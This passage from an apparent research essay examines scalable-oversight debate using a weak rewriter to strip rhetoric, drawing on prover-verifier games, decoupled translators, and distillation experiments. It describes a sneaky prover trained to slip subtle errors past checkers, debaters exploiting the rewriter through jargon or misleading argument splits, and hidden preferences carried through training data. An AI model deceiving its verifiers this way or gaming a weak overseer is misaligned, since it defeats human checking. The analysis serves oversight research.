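The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) prints two of its answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the prover writes that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and gets 75.

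Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer had become hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as solutions written before the game began, and far more of the answers were correct.

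But training the helpful prover raised its accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. This loss is known as the legibility tax.

The game also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, who judged its solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. That result is weak because it comes from a pilot study of ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have become tired or more practised. Still, both sides of a debate would receive the same training, and either could learn to exploit the rewriter's mistakes.

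The size of the verifier mattered too. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these two cases. But a debater might also be unable to adapt to a very weak rewriter if the rewriter ruins good and bad speeches alike.

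### Can models write clearly without losing accuracy?

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then a translator that had to keep the solver's answer while convincing a weaker verifier. A sneaky translator tried to convince the same verifier of wrong answers.

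The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%. Using a translator therefore seems to avoid the loss of accuracy, although Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score.

A translator is similar to a rewriter, but the one in this experiment was built from the same base model as the solver, so it wasn't much weaker. Kim and Lee also count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so a translator could discard the solver's reasoning, write a different proof and still get a full score. In a debate, that would replace Alice's argument with one of the rewriter's own. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

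In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could continue. They cut its reasoning a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and three listener models each continued from there. The original model earned a point whenever a listener reached the same answer, right or wrong.

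On its own, this training lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 for Phi-4, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. When the researchers trained the final answers separately, the models finished 1.8 and 1.5 points above their starting accuracy, but still one to two points below models trained only for correctness. Combining the two rewards into one score left both models less accurate than before training. This is a difficulty for debate, where a single verdict has to serve as the reward for both being right and being readable.

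Using a single listener chosen at random removed most of the benefit, and three copies of one model worked less well than three different models. A developer could likewise train debaters with several different rewriters, so that the debaters don't just learn to suit one. But these listeners were about as capable as the model they listened to, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker listener could follow it.

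Both methods tended to shorten texts, which may not suit a weak rewriter, since small models usually benefited more from longer reasoning traces. Roytburg and colleagues tested twelve models with no special training in legibility on five measures, which reward brevity as well as usefulness to a weaker reader. No model ranked in the top three on all five.

All of this work concerns training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to make a model's outputs easier to check. A debater trained this way should produce arguments that are easier to restate, but the rewriter can still make mistakes in any particular debate.

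### What happens to truths without a simple defence?

We can use the earlier illustrative model to see when a debater would abandon its best argument for a weaker one that survives rewriting better. A correct twelve-step argument wins 80% of debates if left intact and 62% after rewriting. Suppose a two-step argument for the same answer proves less and wins 70% if left intact, or 40% if it loses a step. After rewriting, it wins 67%. A debater trained on rewritten debates will choose the short argument and win about five percentage points more often. But then even people who read the original speeches won't see the better argument.

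Showing the judge the original arguments in some training debates, without telling the debaters which ones, would give the debaters a reason to keep making the long argument. With these numbers, the long argument becomes the better choice once the judge reads the originals in more than about 35% of debates. Showing the originals would also make rhetoric worth learning again.

Some true answers have no short argument to support them. If developers assign the answers, a debater given one of these keeps losing. A debater that can choose its answer, like the solver in the format used by Kenton and colleagues, may learn to give a wrong answer that it can defend in two familiar steps.

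The legibility tax doesn't show how often this would happen. Nearly all grade-school problems have short solutions, so the provers probably weren't giving up answers they couldn't defend simply. They also had to work out each answer in the text the verifier read, and writing for a weak reader may have made them reason worse. Kim and Lee's result fits this explanation, because the loss almost disappeared when a separate model did the explaining. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' study already reason in private before they write, which should avoid much of this loss. But private reasoning doesn't help a debater compress thirty necessary steps into two.

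### Rewriting in smaller pieces

Developers can also have the rewriter paraphrase in chunks. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, paraphrasing solutions this way preserved far more of their value for training than paraphrasing them whole, apparently because the paraphraser shortened them less. The same study suggests a drawback to keeping more of the original text, which is that it can carry hidden preferences. The researchers told Qwen to prefer a particular animal, such as an owl, and removed answers that mentioned or hinted at it. After training on the remaining answers, Llama still stated the preference 34% of the time.

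When Llama paraphrased the answers in chunks before training on them, the preference for owls fell to 11%, compared with 5% when it paraphrased each answer whole. Working in chunks kept more of the mathematics but also let through more of the original author's hidden influence. A preference for owls is very different from persuasive rhetoric, so these percentages don't measure how much a judge would be swayed. But they suggest that the rewriting method that keeps the most content may not remove the most style.

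Rewriting short passages separately also removes context. If one begins with "Stone size therefore confounds the pooled comparison", a rewriter that can't see the previous sentence lacks the reasoning that "therefore" refers to. It may also use different words for the same term in different passages. A sensible compromise would be to let the rewriter read the whole speech but restate one passage at a time. It would have the context, though it might not be able to use it, and it would have less opportunity to leave things out than if it restated the whole speech at once.

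Another option is to divide the argument into claims small enough for the rewriter to handle. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a method in which a prover constructs the whole argument, while a verifier only has to check whether each small claim is valid and follows from what came before. This suggests that a rewriter could restate each claim without understanding the whole argument.

But splitting a step into smaller claims creates more opportunities for error. If a step that survives rewriting 95% of the time is split into three claims, all three have to survive. Splitting helps only if each claim survives more than about 98.3% of the time, since 0.983³ is about 0.95. At 99% per claim, the step's chance of surviving rises to 97%, but at 98% it falls to 94%.

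The rewrite also has to keep the connections between claims. A list can include every fact and still lose the explanation, as Alice's bulleted speech did. One way to prevent this is to state each connection as its own claim, such as "B leads overall because doctors gave it mostly to patients with small stones". A rewriter that doesn't understand the argument is unlikely to supply these claims, so the debater should split the argument into claims. But a dishonest debater can then divide the problem in a misleading way, and the neutral rewrite will preserve it.

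### Does a weak model know what it hasn't understood?

The rewriter could mark passages it can't follow and give them to the judge unchanged. In the illustrative model, if the rewriter recognised half of the steps it was about to spoil and passed them on, the correct side's win rate with a twelve-step argument would rise from 62% to 70%, or to 75% if it recognised 80% of them. These figures assume that the judge can follow the passages the rewriter couldn't, which is least likely when the judge is weaker than the rewriter.

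They also assume that the rewriter can tell when it is confused, and the evidence on this is indirect. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied models with 7 to 15 billion parameters as they worked through mathematics. The confidence the models stated did not reflect their errors, and doubling model size didn't fix this. The models may have failed to detect the errors, or they may have detected them but been unable to express this as a confidence rating. The study also concerns a model's own reasoning, and a model might detect confusion in someone else's text more easily.

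The same study inserted statements of low confidence into the models' reasoning. A statement placed after a real error could prompt the model to go back and fix it, but one placed in correct reasoning also made the model backtrack, and performance fell substantially. So a debater who reads the rewrite might be able to get a mistake fixed by pointing to it. But asking the rewriter to reconsider every passage could make it change some that were already right.

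A model's reasoning may reveal its misunderstandings better than its stated confidence does. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) found that when models failed to understand a question, they often left clues in their reasoning, such as "This is confusing...". The researchers trained other programs to detect these failures from the text or from the model's internal activity. A developer could check the rewriter's reasoning in the same way and pass on any passage that seemed to confuse it. But the questions in that study were difficult because of the language they were written in. A rewriter that takes "confounds" to mean "confuses" may show no confusion, because its mistaken reading makes sense to it.

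Partial understanding is probably harder to detect than complete failure. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models with questions about comparable passages in several languages. When a model did worse in one language, it most often gave a partial answer in place of a correct one, rather than an answer unrelated to the passage. If difficult arguments have a similar effect, a struggling rewriter will usually produce something close to the original with a condition missing, and may see no reason to flag the omission.

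A rewriter could also mark the wrong passages. *Trust but Verify* warns that a model near the limit of its knowledge may reject sound arguments as well as miss flawed ones. Phi-3-Mini judged mathematical reasoning quite well but did little better than guessing on science, so it might be fairly good at judging which proofs it can restate but poor at judging which chemistry arguments it can.

Testing whether the rewriter understands an argument may work better than asking it. Alice could submit the earlier question about doctors tossing a coin along with her speech. If the rewriter answered wrongly, the judge would receive her original. A debater who wanted to keep its style could submit an unreasonably hard question, so either someone else would have to write the questions or each side could exempt only a limited number of passages from rewriting.

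Even if the rewriter detected every passage it couldn't rewrite well and left it unchanged, some of the debaters' style would still reach the judge. Bob could fill a weak passage with so much jargon that the rewriter left it unchanged, and the judge would read it exactly as he wrote it. The unchanged passages would also show which side had made the more complex case. Some judges might take this as a sign of expertise and others as a sign of evasion, and neither has much to do with who is right. Leaving the matching part of the opponent's speech unchanged too would partly hide the difference, but would let more style through.

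### Letting the judge see the originals

Showing the judge both the original speeches and the rewrites is a simpler way to protect the content. By Blackwell's argument, an ideal judge can't do worse with both than with either one alone, because it can ignore the less useful one. A real judge could notice that "in each size group" appears in Alice's speech but not in the rewrite, even without knowing why the phrase matters.

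Noticing every such change is much harder, as disagreements among annotators of simplified scientific texts suggest. Reading both versions also takes time, and a hurried judge may read only the easier one.

A judge who reads the original arguments is exposed to all of their rhetoric again. Comparing them with a plain version may not protect the judge, since spotting a manipulative style didn't make people more accurate in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The judge could instead start with the rewrites and open an original passage only when the debaters disagree about what it says. This would limit the exposure, although a debater could dispute a passage just to get the judge to read its original wording.

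A developer could also skip rewriting for hard questions, where the content loss is likely to exceed the style advantage removed. In the earlier example, rewriting gained about 5 points in debates with a two-step argument and lost about 10 in debates with a twelve-step one. Suppose the two kinds are equally common. Compared with never rewriting:

| Policy | Average change in the correct side's win rate |
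|---|---|
| Rewrite every debate | −2.5 points |
| Rewrite only the two-step debates | +2.4 points |
| The same, but sort 20% of debates wrongly | +0.9 points |

Sorting stops being worthwhile when about a third of the debates go into the wrong group. These figures are still based on the earlier assumption that the wrong side always has the style advantage.

Long speeches are a poor sign of a hard question, because a debater who wanted to avoid the rewriter could write more. Sorting by the question alone, before anyone writes a speech, would avoid this and treat both sides alike. But some questions that look simple need a long argument, as with the two kidney-stone treatments. Skipping the rewrite also exposes judges to rhetoric on the technical questions where they may find it hardest to check the claims behind the jargon.

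### Training a better rewriter

The most direct remedy is to improve the rewriter's understanding. Training Llama on Qwen's solutions greatly improved its mathematics, but it also transferred the animal preference. If a dangerous aim transferred in the same way, the rewriter would no longer be trustworthy.

Training Llama 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, reduced the transferred preference from 34% to 2% without hurting its performance in mathematics. The researchers think repetition may lead a model to memorise particular wordings instead of learning the hidden pattern, but they aren't sure why the method works or whether it would work for more complex traits.

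Another method was to tell Llama during training that it loved the animal, and to remove this instruction afterwards. This is meant to tie the preference to the instruction, so that it disappears when the instruction is removed. The method worked better when the instruction named the trait more precisely, so it may not help against an aim that nobody has identified. Mixing in Llama's own answers reduced the preference, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics.

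*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* acknowledges that a fondness for owls is only a stand-in for misalignment, and that Llama may just have become more likely to say the word "owl". Even if these methods removed every unwanted aim, they might not produce a good rewriter. The study measured how well Llama solved problems, and more capable models have often overstated their sources as much as weaker ones. Training a small model to restate text faithfully, as RePro did, may be safer than making it more capable generally. This training doesn't raise the same doubts about trust, but it won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

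These remedies can be combined, for instance by training debaters to write plainly and a rewriter to work passage by passage. They differ in what they protect, how much style they let through, and how much evidence supports them:

| Remedy | What it saves | What it gives back to rhetoric | How well it is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward debaters on the rewritten debate | Arguments that they can put more plainly | Tricks that survive rewriting | Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar method on easy mathematics, with human checkers |
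| Rewrite in short passages | Steps lost through shortening | Some of the author's style | Indirectly, by training models on paraphrases |
| Split arguments into small claims | Steps too dense to restate | The debater's choice of how to divide the problem | Mostly an argument from how checking works |
| Pass on passages the rewriter can't follow | Steps it knows it would spoil | All the style in those passages, and a sign of which side was complex | Indirect and mostly discouraging evidence that weak models know their limits |
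| Show both versions | Whatever the judge can recover by comparing them | Nearly everything | Proved for an ideal judge only |
| Skip hard questions | Long arguments on those questions | All the style on those questions | Illustrative calculation |
| Train a more capable rewriter | Steps lost through misunderstanding | Little, if the rewriter stays trustworthy | Tested on mathematical skill, with an animal preference in place of misalignment |
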